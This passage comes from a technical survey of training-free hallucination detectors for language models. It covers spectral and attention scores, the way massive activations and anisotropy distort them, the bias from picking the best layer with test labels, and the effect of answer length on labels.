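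Larger errors were easier to detect, especially for the Attention Score. The Hidden Score was no better than chance on word counts. With 80 correct and 80 wrong answers, a score that performs at chance has a standard error of about 0.05. Each figure is also already the best of 32 layers.

The best layer also depended on the subject. For multiplication it was one of the last two layers, where the states are close to the model's prediction of the next token. For dates and counts it was usually near the middle of the network. A single internal response to falsehood is therefore unlikely to explain all three results.

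The other four faults show how much the scores respond to things other than false claims:

- The fault called under-confidence adds "probably" or "maybe" before the number, but at the most severe level it adds "not". The result, such as "is not 2438", is a false statement rather than a hesitant one. The Hidden Score's AUROC was 0.99 for multiplication, 0.80 for dates and 0.56 for counts.
- An irrelevant reply correctly answers a question that nobody asked, so the Hidden Score's AUROC of 0.94 on these replies comes from flagging true statements.
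- An incoherent reply repeats the sentence with different wrong numbers before ending with the right one. With four repetitions, the Hidden Score fell almost every time, for an AUROC of 0.03, while matrix entropy reached 1.00.
- An incomplete reply stops after as little as 70% of its length, so the Hidden Score's AUROC of 0.83 on these replies may involve no false claim at all.

The Hidden Score and matrix entropy both measure the spread of the same Gram matrix, yet they moved in opposite directions on the incoherent replies. This is a problem for the idea that errors make representations more diffuse. The Hidden Score is an average over tokens, but matrix entropy is not, and its maximum rises with the number of tokens. The meaning of "more diffuse" is therefore unclear unless the formula is specified.

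### Why pooling subjects removes the signal

AUROC drops to 0.57 on the pooled questions because it compares every wrong answer with every correct one, including answers on other subjects. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 2 on one subject, while on another subject the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong answer scores 6. Each subject has an AUROC of 1 on its own. When the subjects are pooled, the wrong answer that scored 2 ranks below the correct answer that scored 5, so one of the four comparisons is wrong and the AUROC is 0.75.

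A rough calculation gives pooled AUROCs close to those Yeats and colleagues measured. With three subjects of about equal size, one third of the pairs come from the same subject. The Hidden Score ranks 71% of these correctly (the mean of 0.92, 0.69 and 0.53). If the subjects' scores don't overlap at all, half of the remaining pairs are in the right order, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.57, the same as the measured value. The same calculation gives 0.56 for matrix entropy, which also matches, and 0.58 for the Attention Score, slightly below the measured 0.60. This is only approximate evidence because the best layers differ, but it suggests that differences between subjects almost completely determine how answers on different subjects rank.

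Yeats and colleagues suggest that the Attention Score is less affected because softmax keeps attention weights on a fixed scale. Hidden states have no such limit, and the scores based on them varied much more for word counts than for multiplication. Yin and colleagues' dimension estimates also varied between datasets. On TriviaQA, the corrected dimension was 8.68 for correct answers and 11.97 for wrong ones, but on CoQA it was 13.98 for correct answers. A threshold between the two TriviaQA values would flag a typical correct answer on CoQA as wrong.

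### Comparing an answer with altered copies

Perturbation normalization removes much of this difference between subjects by measuring how many standard deviations an answer's score lies from the mean score of its altered copies. If the original answer is correct and scores 10, while its six altered copies score 12, 13, 12, 13, 12 and 13, the normalized score is −5. If the original answer is wrong and scores 12, while the copies score 10, 13, 12, 13, 12 and 12, the normalized score is 0.

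The seven texts share a subject, sentence and approximate length, so subtracting the mean removes most of the effect of these features. On pooled questions with the smallest errors, matrix entropy and the Hidden Score both reached an AUROC of 0.96. The change in spread caused by changing the number was highly informative on these questions, although the absolute amount of spread was almost useless.

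Yeats and colleagues tested only the three internal scores, so this result doesn't establish that spread is the best quantity to compare. The correct number is often also the most probable one, so comparing the model's probability for each of the seven numbers might work equally well.

The method is also less simple than a single-pass score. The researchers suggest using another language model to locate the answer within the reply, and checking each fact separately in a reply with 20 facts would take 120 extra passes.

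### Confident errors and the limits of the theory

The evidence supports a link between spread and a model's uncertainty or the implausibility of text under the model. For sampled answers, the entropy argument explains this link at least approximately. For a single answer, the best support is the correlation with surprisal and the comparison with altered copies. In both cases, the scores measure how the model responds to the text, so they indicate an error only when the model's expectations are right.

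Confident, repeated errors are the clearest counterexample. When LLaMA-7B named the Detroit Red Wings in all ten samples, EigenScore had no disagreement to measure. Sriramanan and colleagues criticize consistency methods because a model often repeats similar errors. Their own reasoning doesn't cover these errors either, because it relies on the model producing the true version at least some of the time. If the model never does, there is no reason to expect the false version to disturb its internal states. The conflict explanation excludes such cases by definition.

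Normalization wouldn't solve this problem either. Yeats and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves, and many were numbers the model would probably never have produced. A model that has learned the wrong date for an event may respond to that date as it would to a correct one. The wrong date would then score lower than its altered copies, and the detector would accept it. Local intrinsic dimension doesn't depend on disagreement or internal conflict, so it could in principle detect such an error, but only if the model represents the error differently from facts it has learned correctly.

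## Do outlier dimensions and anisotropy distort the scores?

A few extreme values in the hidden states can account for nearly all of a Gram matrix, and they depend more on the model and a token's position than on whether the answer is true. The explanations for spread instead attribute it to many differences between hidden states combined. The extreme values leave the log-determinant largely intact but push matrix entropy almost to zero.

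### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the cosine between two random tokens' states would average zero. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this average in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and found it above zero in every layer after the input. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. This tendency to point in similar directions is called anisotropy. In GPT-2, words from the same sentence were no more similar than words chosen at random, so you could infer little about a sentence from a high cosine between two of its words.

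Much of this effect comes from a few coordinates. The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate, so *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) could measure how much each coordinate contributes. In the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, one to five of the 768 coordinates dominated the sum. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for over 99% of the average cosine.

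After removing one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. A geometric measure can therefore depend almost entirely on coordinates that have little effect on the model's predictions.

### Massive activations

An outlier dimension has large values for most tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a different pattern, in which a few coordinates take enormous values at only a few tokens. In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values were this extreme. These massive activations did not occur in any of the outlier dimensions of Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B.

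The tokens with massive activations differ between models. In Llama-2-13B, only the first token has them. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break has them too. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama-2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. Replacing these activations with their averages left the model's performance almost unchanged, but setting them to zero destroyed it. A detector should therefore correct a recorded copy of the hidden states, not the states the model is still using.

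Newer models show the same pattern. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced it in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early layers add the large values, the middle layers carry them, and a few late layers cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they appear in layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers. Many detectors use middle layers, where these values are at full size.

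In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues studied six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including QwQ-32B and Ministral-3-3B. In each, a single coordinate in the input to an early feedforward network controls the massive activations. They found this using sequences of random tokens, so the effect doesn't require meaningful text or a false claim. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, but Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found activations of up to 7,100 in one such model, Mixtral-8x7B.

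Massive activations aren't universal. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) surveyed a wide range of models and found none in OLMo-2-7B when the input began with the usual beginning-of-sequence token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing how a model normalizes its hidden states, without making it a worse language model. So anyone applying a spectral score to a new model should first check whether it has massive activations.

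### A large component shared by every token

To imitate an outlier dimension with a constant value, suppose three token states of length one each gain the same component of size 30 in a direction perpendicular to all of them. The table compares three states that are perpendicular to each other before the change with three whose pairwise cosine is 0.95.

| | Perpendicular states | States with cosine 0.95 | Gap |
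|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues before | 1, 1, 1 | 0.05, 0.05, 2.9 | |
| Mean log-determinant before | 0 | −1.642 | 1.64 |
| Matrix entropy before | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Eigenvalues after | 1, 1, 2701 | 0.05, 0.05, 2702.9 | |
| Mean log-determinant after | 2.634 | 0.637 | 2.00 |
| Matrix entropy after | 0.0066 | 0.0004 | 0.006 |

The outlier changes only the largest eigenvalue. The log-determinant gives each eigenvalue's logarithm equal weight, so the two small eigenvalues still separate the cases. The gap between the two log-determinants widens slightly, because the largest eigenvalues, which had partly offset the difference, are now almost equal. Matrix entropy depends on each eigenvalue's share of the total, and the largest now makes up over 99.9% of it in both cases, so both entropies are close to zero.

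A smaller gap between scores doesn't lower AUROC if their order stays the same. But matrix entropy becomes unreliable when the outlier's size varies between texts. Suppose one text has states with a cosine of 0.90 before a shared outlier component of 45 is added, while another has a cosine of 0.95 and a component of 30. The first text has higher entropy without the outlier (0.29 versus 0.17) but lower entropy with it (0.00040 versus 0.00044). The mean log-determinant still ranks the first text higher with the outlier included (1.37 versus 0.64).

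The drawback of this protection is that the log-determinant is sensitive to small eigenvalues. Very small ones may consist mostly of noise, and the constant α added to the diagonal determines how much they affect the score. Without α, an eigenvalue's logarithm falls by 2.30 when the eigenvalue falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001. With α = 0.001, it falls by only 0.09. Two implementations with different constants can therefore rank the same texts differently.

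Outliers also cause rounding errors. The value of 2,622 in Llama-2-7B contributes 6.9 million to the Gram matrix when squared. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.5 apart at that size, so an eigenvalue of 0.05 can be lost to rounding. Computing the singular values directly from the hidden states avoids most of this problem because it doesn't square the large numbers first. In float16, the largest value is about 65,500, so the squared value would overflow. Owen and colleagues report that some activations in Gemma-3 exceed this limit even before squaring.

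### One very large token

Massive activations usually make one or a few states much longer than the others. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that this lowers matrix entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is at least the sum of all the states' squared projections onto any one direction. Along the first state's direction, this sum is M plus some fraction of R, so the largest eigenvalue is at least M.

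If M is 100 times R, the largest eigenvalue is at least 99% of the sum of all eigenvalues. With 100 tokens, the paper's bound then limits matrix entropy to about 0.10, even if the other 99 states point in different directions. Without the large token, 100 such states could have an entropy of up to 4.61.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama-3-8B by removing the first feedforward network's contribution to the first token. Matrix entropy in the middle layers stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In an intact model, matrix entropy at these layers mainly measures how much larger the norm of the first token's hidden state is than the norms of the others.

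The Hidden Score changes much less. If one token's state has length 1,000 instead of 1 and is perpendicular to the others, the log-determinant rises by log 1,000² = 13.8. The score divides this by the number of tokens m:

| Tokens in the text | Increase in the Hidden Score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 |

This matters when a detector compares very short texts with longer ones. The difference of 1.24 between 10 and 100 tokens is larger than the 0.81 difference between the pairs of states with cosines of 0.2 and 0.9 in the earlier examples. It matters much less when a long prompt comes first. After a 150-token prompt, the increase for a 10-token answer is only 0.005 greater than for a 20-token answer.

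A second large token adds little if it points in the same direction as the first. If two states each have a component of 1,000 in the same direction and otherwise differ as before, the log-determinant rises by 14.5, compared with 13.8 for one such state. Small changes in the outlier's size also have little effect. The variation of about 5.5% that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B would change the Hidden Score of a 100-token text by about 0.001. In the example with one token of length 1,000, it would change matrix entropy by about 10%.

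Matrix entropy can still work when every text starts with the same token, as in Yeats and colleagues' templated multiplication answers. Its best layer on those answers was also near the end of the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the other tokens' states grow in these late layers, which reduces the first token's dominance from a factor of over 1,000 to less than 10.

The D-Score is more vulnerable to outliers because its cut-off is a fraction of the largest singular value. Adding a singular value of 1,000 to the earlier example of 10, 4, 2.5 and 0.5 would raise the cut-off from 2 to 200 and reduce the score from 3 to 1. A larger tolerance, chosen on calibration data, can compensate if the outlier is stable, but it may not suit another model.

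Massive activations affect the Attention Score indirectly, because they cause other tokens to attend heavily to the token that carries them. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first token received 89% of the attention in the layer after the massive activations appeared. When Mao and colleagues changed the controlling coordinate enough to remove the massive activations, this share fell to 46%. If half of a token's remaining attention goes to itself, this change would raise the log of its self-attention weight from −2.90 to −1.31. In the middle and late layers, attention to the first token also varies between prompts, so the Attention Score may partly measure this variation.

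EigenScore and HaloScope use only the last token of each answer, so they usually avoid the first token's massive activations. They could still be affected in models such as Mistral-7B if the answer ends with a punctuation mark that has a massive activation.

### Remedies

The right correction depends on whether the outlier affects all tokens or only a few. The table gives the size of the outlier after each correction, for 100 tokens with 4,096 coordinates. Standardizing and whitening need statistics from other texts, and the example assumes that one in every 1,000 tokens in those texts has the same massive activation.

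| Correction | Component of 30 in every token | Component of 1,000 in one token |
|---|---|---|
| Centring over features | 29.99 | 999.8 |
| Centring over tokens | 0 | 990, plus −10 in every other token |
| Dropping the first token | 30 | 0, if the outlier is in the first token |
| Standardizing or whitening | 0 | About 32, in standard deviations |

*INSIDE* centres over features, which hardly changes either outlier because it subtracts the average of thousands of coordinates. Centring over tokens removes a constant shared component completely, but it also makes one eigenvalue zero, so the log-determinant depends on α. With a single large token, it can make the distortion worse because it gives every other token a component ten times its original length.

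Dropping the first token is the simplest remedy for models like Llama-2-13B. It isn't enough for Llama-2-7B, where a full stop or line break can also carry massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) gives an example where Mistral-7B's massive activation is at the first full stop, unless the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence token. A more general rule would be to drop every token whose hidden state has a norm many times the median, which also requires no labels.

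Standardizing subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation. The large token's outlier of 32 then no longer dominates, because an ordinary state with 4,096 standardized coordinates has a length of about 64. But if the reference texts contain few tokens with massive activations, the standard deviation will be too small and the outlier will remain large.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how closely the resulting similarities matched human judgments of word similarity. Standardizing worked best overall. Subtracting the average alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also varied widely. Removing the leading principal components usually helped, but how much depended on the number removed. Replacing each coordinate with its rank helped in every layer and needed no reference texts, though it was often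 less effective than standardizing.

Whitening rotates the states onto their principal components and scales each component to a variance of one. Unlike standardizing, this also removes correlations between coordinates. A detector can't whiten a text with that text's own covariance, because full whitening would give every text the same flat spectrum and therefore the same spectral score. Whitening also amplifies directions with very little variance, which may contain useful information or only noise.

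### The 2026 whitening study

Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, applied whitening to the final hidden states of GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The study used 30 prompts for each of three supposed kinds of hallucination:

- Vague openings such as "For example", meant to make the model drift.
- Ambiguous openings such as "The bank announced record levels of", meant to lead it to the wrong meaning.
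- Nonsensical or pseudo-academic openings, meant to exceed its knowledge.

Korun estimated the whitening transformation from about 2,400 states generated from 40 other prompts. The transformation kept 256 principal components, which held 99.7% of the variance. Korun then grouped the whitened states into 40 clusters and measured the cosine between each new state and the nearest cluster centre. Before whitening, these cosines were all close to 0.993.

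After whitening, the average cosine was 0.180 for the ambiguous prompts and 0.168 for the nonsensical ones. It was higher for the ambiguous prompts in all 20 runs, each with a different random seed, but the difference remained statistically significant in only eight after correction for multiple comparisons. The median effect size was 0.31 (0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation), equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.66. The length of the unwhitened states separated the two groups less well, with an effect size of 0.16 and significant results in four runs.

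The study also shows that small samples can mislead. With 15 prompts per group, the entropy of a state's similarities to the clusters seemed to separate vague from nonsensical prompts, and the difference was significant in 13 of 20 runs. With 30 prompts per group, it was significant in only one. Changing the random seed hadn't exposed the problem because every run used the same prompts.

Korun's experiment is too limited to support the paper's conclusion that whitening is necessary for geometric hallucination detection. Korun assigned types according to the prompt and had no group of correct answers, so the AUROC of 0.66 measures how well two prompt types were separated, not true and false answers. Korun also didn't test the Hidden Score or the matrix entropy of an answer's tokens. At most, the study shows that whitening can reveal a small difference that anisotropy had hidden in one old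 model.

### Does correcting outliers improve detection?

*INSIDE* reports a small gain from feature clipping, which is the closest evidence from real answers. Clipping also changes what the model writes, so the gain could come from different answers rather than a less distorted score. Sriramanan and colleagues saw no noticeable difference when they centred the Hidden Score's matrix, but centring over features leaves these outliers almost unchanged.

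Comparing each answer with altered copies produced a much larger gain on templated answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of outliers either, because it also corrects for differences between subjects. The comparison would cancel much of an outlier's distortion because the original answer and its copies begin with the same tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation of the copies' scores would also restore the scale of matrix entropy if an outlier had compressed it.

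None of these experiments shows that correcting outliers improves AUROC on answers a model wrote itself. Researchers could easily test this by computing each score from the same recorded states with and without the correction. The calculations above suggest that the correction would change matrix entropy more than the Hidden Score, especially in the middle layers.

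## How much supervision enters through the choice of layer and token?

A training-free score has a different version for each combination of layer, tokens and other settings. Researchers often use labelled answers to choose a version, so how much a published result relies on labels depends on how they made that choice.

### What the formulas leave open

A developer who wants to use one of these formulas still has to decide:

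- which layer to read, and which heads if the score uses attention maps
- which tokens to include, how to combine them, and whether the prompt counts
- the size of any constant, such as α, and the number of directions or neighbours
- whether a high score means that the answer is false.

The table shows how researchers made these choices for the main methods.

| Method | Layer | Tokens or heads | Other settings | Role of labels |
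|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | All answer tokens | None | None |
| EigenScore | Middle | Last token of each answer | α = 0.001, ten answers | A test on CoQA supports the layer and token |
| Hidden Score | Best of all layers | All tokens, with the prompt | None | Test labels decide the layer |
| Attention Score | Best of all layers | All tokens and all heads | None | Test labels decide the layer |
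| D-Score | Best layer for each model | All tokens | Tolerance τ | Labels decide the layer |
| RAUQ | Highest result in the middle third | One head per layer, by a fixed rule | α = 0.2 or 0.9 | Labels from other data decide α |
| Local intrinsic dimension | The one after the layer with the highest total dimension | Last token | 500 neighbours | Detection results inspired the layer rule |
| TOHA | All layers | Up to ten heads | None | About 50 labelled answers decide the heads |
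| HaloScope | Best on validation data | Last token | Number of directions, threshold | 100 labelled answers decide all three |

Of the spectral scores, EigenScore comes closest to using fixed settings. Chen and colleagues used the middle layer for every model and set their clipping cut-off by a statistical rule of thumb. The only layer comparison they report uses LLaMA-7B on CoQA, so their results on other models and question sets don't depend on tuning the layer for each.

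All nine methods flag high values as hallucinations, but the direction is still a choice. For example, the perplexity AUROCs that Sriramanan and colleagues list for wrong entities and wrong relations assume opposite directions. If both used the same direction, one AUROC would be about 0.4.

### LLM-Check, layer by layer

The Hidden Score performed best at layer 20 in Llama-2-7B and at layer 15 in Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, while the Attention Score performed best at layers 19 to 23.

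The Attention Score depends on the layer much more than the Hidden Score does. Sriramanan and colleagues describe the Hidden Score's performance on FAVA-Annotation as extremely stable across the layers of Llama-2-7B, and recommend layer 20. The Attention Score's performance oscillates strongly and is close to its best between layers 19 and 23.

Even within that range, the best layer depends on the evaluation metric. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the Attention Score caught 25 of the 167 hallucinated passages at layer 21 but 39 at layer 19, although layer 19 had a slightly lower AUROC. The paper's main table uses layer 21. Someone who needs few false alarms would prefer layer 19, but they would need labels to find that out.

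### What picking the best of 32 layers does to the result

Suppose a score contains no information about errors. Its AUROC will still differ from 0.5 by chance. With n₁ hallucinated and n₂ correct passages, the standard deviation of the AUROC is:

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

With 167 passages in each class, the AUROC of a useless layer has a standard deviation of 0.0316 around 0.5. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 useless layers would have an average AUROC of about 0.565. If the labels were also used to choose the sign of each layer's score, the average would be about 0.574.

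The Hidden Score's 0.584 on Llama-2-7B is not far above this. The best of 32 independent useless layers would reach it about 12% of the time, and a single useless layer fixed in advance would reach it 0.4% of the time. The true probability lies between these, because each layer adds to the previous one's output, so neighbouring layers give similar scores. The flat curve suggests that the 32 layers amount to only a few independent attempts, but it doesn't rule out luck, because every layer scores the same 334 passages and a chance pattern in them could affect every layer. The similar results on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B have the same limitation. The evidence that the Hidden Score works on this mixture of errors is therefore weak.

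The Attention Score's 0.723 is seven standard deviations above chance, which selection alone can't explain, but selection could still have inflated it. If layers 19 to 23 were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the best of the five would add about 0.03 on average.

The choice of layer matters more in the smaller sets that Sriramanan and colleagues built for each kind of error, where the best layer ranged from 5 to 21. The table shows their results, with the layer in parentheses, beside the average for the best of 32 independent, uninformative layers.

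| Passages | Best of 32 useless layers | Hidden Score | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors (334) | 0.565 | 0.584 (20) | 0.723 (21) |
| Wrong entity (374) | 0.562 | 0.679 (20) | 0.646 (20) |
| Subjective statement (182) | 0.589 | 0.563 (15) | 0.671 (21) |
| Unverifiable claim (174) | 0.591 | 0.633 (20) | 0.678 (5) |
| Invented thing or concept (120) | 0.610 | 0.805 (20) | 0.752 (20) |
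| Wrong relation (50) | 0.671 | 0.587 (21) | 0.643 (21) |

For wrong relations, both scores are below what selecting among useless layers could achieve, so these results are almost no evidence that either method works. The Hidden Score's result for subjective statements is equally uninformative. Its result for invented things is far too high for layer selection to explain, and selection doesn't explain the good results for wrong entities either.

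A permutation test would replace these rough figures with an exact comparison. A researcher shuffles the labels, finds the best layer again, and repeats this a few thousand times. The results show how well the best layer does by chance, and they account for the similarity between layers. The test needs no further runs of the model, because the scores for each layer stay the same.

### Does the best layer hold on other data and models?

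Tuning the layer is more than a minor problem because the best choice seems to vary between datasets. Sriramanan and colleagues found that even early layers gave the best results on the SelfCheckGPT sentences, unlike on FAVA and RAGTruth. They attribute this to the earlier sentences included in each SelfCheckGPT input.

Most other evidence comes from supervised probes, which read the same hidden states. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared seven models and found the best layer at 9% of the network's depth in GPT-2 Small, 25% in Pythia-6.9B, 59% in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. A rule such as "use the middle layer" would select a layer far from the best one in most of these models, though how much this hurts detection depends on how sharply performance falls away from the best layer.

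*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) suggests counting from the end of the network instead. At one of the two token positions tested, the median best layer was 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end in Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, respectively. This distance was quite consistent across model sizes but less so across datasets. At the same position, the median was 15 layers for TriviaQA, 11 for a set of mathematics problems and 9 for medical questions. At the other position, it ranged from 3 to 15 layers across datasets. A developer who tuned the layer on trivia would therefore start from the wrong layer for medical questions.

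A probe may work almost as well on a layer near the best one. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the best layer was 14 for a Llama model, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen, but on one question set, each of Qwen's layers 17 to 21 had an AUROC above 0.93. Combining several good layers improved on the best single layer by less than 0.01. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tested classifiers that mark where a hallucination begins. A randomly drawn set of layers did about as well as the layers picked by a published heuristic, or better. This was a single draw on one small model, but it shows why a rule for choosing layers should be compared with a random choice.

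A training-free score may tolerate a change of layer less well than a probe does. A probe learns new weights for each layer, so it can adapt when the same information appears in a different form. The Attention Score applies one fixed formula at every layer, and it varies widely between layers as a result.

Some fixed formulas are much less sensitive to the choice of layer. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) tested a kernel-based measure of dependence between hidden representations at all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, the AUC hardly changed across layers, with a slight peak near the middle. For such a score, using labels to choose the layer adds little, and a developer can safely use the middle one.

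### The token can matter more than the layer

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, compared the last token of the whole answer with the last token of its first sentence. Two instruction-tuned models wrote answers of up to 30 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B often reached this limit, while Mistral-7B usually stopped after one sentence. The researchers located the end of the first sentence with a simple rule that looks for a full stop and skips those in abbreviations, initials and decimal numbers.

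The table gives the AUROC averaged over five question sets. Semantic entropy, which uses text instead of hidden states, was computed from only the first sentence of each sampled answer.

| Method | Llama, full answer | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, full answer | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.550 | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
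| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Trained probe | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

On Llama, this change alone raised EigenScore from near chance to a useful level. It helped because the last token's hidden state reflects where the text happened to stop, and ten samples can stop in ten different places even if they all give the same answer. For example, when asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, Llama named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself until the length limit cut it off mid-sentence.

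Trailing text should also affect the Hidden Score. Repetition lowers the score, so a wrong answer followed by repetition could look more reliable than the same answer alone. Wang, Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

Truncation needs no labels, but it assumes that the first sentence contains the answer. Asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". A detector that uses only the first sentence would evaluate "No", even though the final answer was yes. Truncation would be even less suitable for a model that reasons at length before it answers, or for a report with a separate claim in every sentence.

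### Choosing a layer without labels

The same paper tests several label-free rules for choosing the layer. Each rule computes a number at every layer from a collection of answers:

- RankMe picks the layer where the answers' hidden states have the highest effective rank.
- The curvature rule picks the layer where the path from one token's state to the next turns least sharply.
- Another rule picks the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension.

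Wang, Cao and colleagues estimate the dimension from the distances between each answer's state and its two nearest neighbours. They divide the larger distance by the smaller. In a space of dimension d, the share of points with a ratio above x is x⁻ᵈ, so a median ratio of 1.41 gives a dimension of 2, and a median of 1.07 gives about 10.

They noticed that the dimension tends to peak twice, once in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. They suspect that the later peak reflects details of wording. Their own rule, FEPoID, therefore takes the earliest peak, unless the dimension then climbs steadily to a higher value within the next w layers. Suppose w is 3 and the dimensions of eight layers are 6, 9, 8, 10, 13, 12, 11 and 15. The rule rejects the peak of 9 because the next three values climb steadily from 8 to 13. It accepts the peak of 13 because the next three values fall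 before reaching 15.

The table gives the average AUROC of a probe at the layer each rule picked, using the last token of the full answer. The rule in the last row uses labels to pick the layer with the lowest validation loss.

| Rule | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
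| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |

FEPoID matched the label-based rule on questions and beat it on summaries, though it did slightly worse on Llama-3.2-1B (0.706 compared with 0.711). These results are the best evidence so far that a developer can find a good layer without labels.

The rule doesn't yet solve the problem for training-free scores. The detector in these tests was a probe trained on 7,200 to 9,000 labelled answers, so labels were already available. Nobody has shown that the layer where a probe works best is also the best layer for a log-determinant. The rule also has a setting, w, which was 7 for most models but 3 for the smallest. The rule came from inspecting results on these question sets, so it needs testing on new ones.

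Wang, Cao and colleagues got the near-chance results in the table of token positions using Yin and colleagues' layer rule for local intrinsic dimension. They found that the layer it picked often performed well below the best one. EigenScore's middle layer also performed fairly far below the best layer.

Another way to avoid choosing a layer is to combine them all, which takes little extra compute because one forward pass produces every layer. This didn't work for HaloScope, and Du and colleagues attribute the failure to the layers near the input and output, which separate true and false answers poorly.

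### Spending a few labels

If no fixed rule is reliable, a developer can label some answers and use them to choose the layer. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest this after plotting the Attention Score's results by layer for 5, 20 and 50 pairs of passages. The general pattern started to appear even in these small samples. The samples came from the same dataset as the full results, so this doesn't test whether the choice holds on other data.

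Five pairs are also very few for choosing among 32 layers. The table shows how well the best of 32 independent useless layers would appear to work.

| Labelled pairs | Average AUROC of the best useless layer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.62 |
| 167 | 0.565 |

Similarity between layers makes the problem less severe in practice, but with five pairs a useless layer can easily look better than a good one. Fifty pairs are a more sensible minimum. At three minutes per answer, labelling 100 answers takes five hours.

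Someone who has these labels could train a probe instead, but this is difficult with only a few dozen answers. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can usually fit any labels given to 40 answers, even random ones, so it needs strong constraints to learn anything that carries over to new answers. Choosing one of 32 layers is much less likely to overfit.

In the LLM-Check paper, classifiers trained on about 200 passages did much worse than the Attention Score, which suggests that a tuned score is the better use of few labels, but the comparison was uneven. The paper reports classifiers for only layers 20 and 30, while the Attention Score used whichever of 32 layers did best on the test labels. The classifiers' test set also had only about 100 passages, which gives a standard error of almost 0.06. Du and colleagues' supervised classifier, trained on 512 labelled answers, did well on TruthfulQA.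 A probe probably starts to beat a tuned score somewhere in the hundreds of labels, but the exact number will vary with the model and the task.

### A fair protocol

One of two fair ways to compare a training-free score with other methods is to fix every choice before looking at any results. *PARALLAX* (2026) does this for layers, reading hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the network's depth in all twelve architectures it tests. A spectral score would also need a fixed rule for choosing tokens, a fixed regularizer and a fixed sign. Its result would then show the performance a user without labels can expect.

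The alternative is to give all methods the same labelled validation set and keep the test answers out of every decision. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, followed a careful version of this procedure for models that answer questions about images. They trained a separate detector for each layer and attention head, ranked the detectors on one half of the validation data, used the other half to decide which of the best ones to combine, and measured final performance on separate test data. In a comparison with training-free scores, the probe should train on the same validation labels that are used to choose a layer for the scores. Any advantage the score has would then come from using those labels more efficiently.

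LLM-Check could meet this standard with little extra work. FAVA's training data contain passages with and without errors, so Sriramanan and colleagues could choose the layer using those passages and report the Attention Score at that layer on the human-annotated ones. The result would probably be lower than 0.723, because the training errors are synthetic and the best layer for detecting them may differ, but it would estimate how the score performs on data that weren't used to choose the layer.

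## Do the scores detect errors, or answer length and labelling mistakes?

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it, and the most common automatic labels depend heavily on answer length. Reference answers in question sets are often only a word or two long. A correct answer written as a full sentence overlaps only slightly with such a reference, so a ROUGE threshold often labels it incorrect. Many detection scores also change with answer length, so a score can match the labels well without detecting errors.

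### How a shared bias raises AUROC

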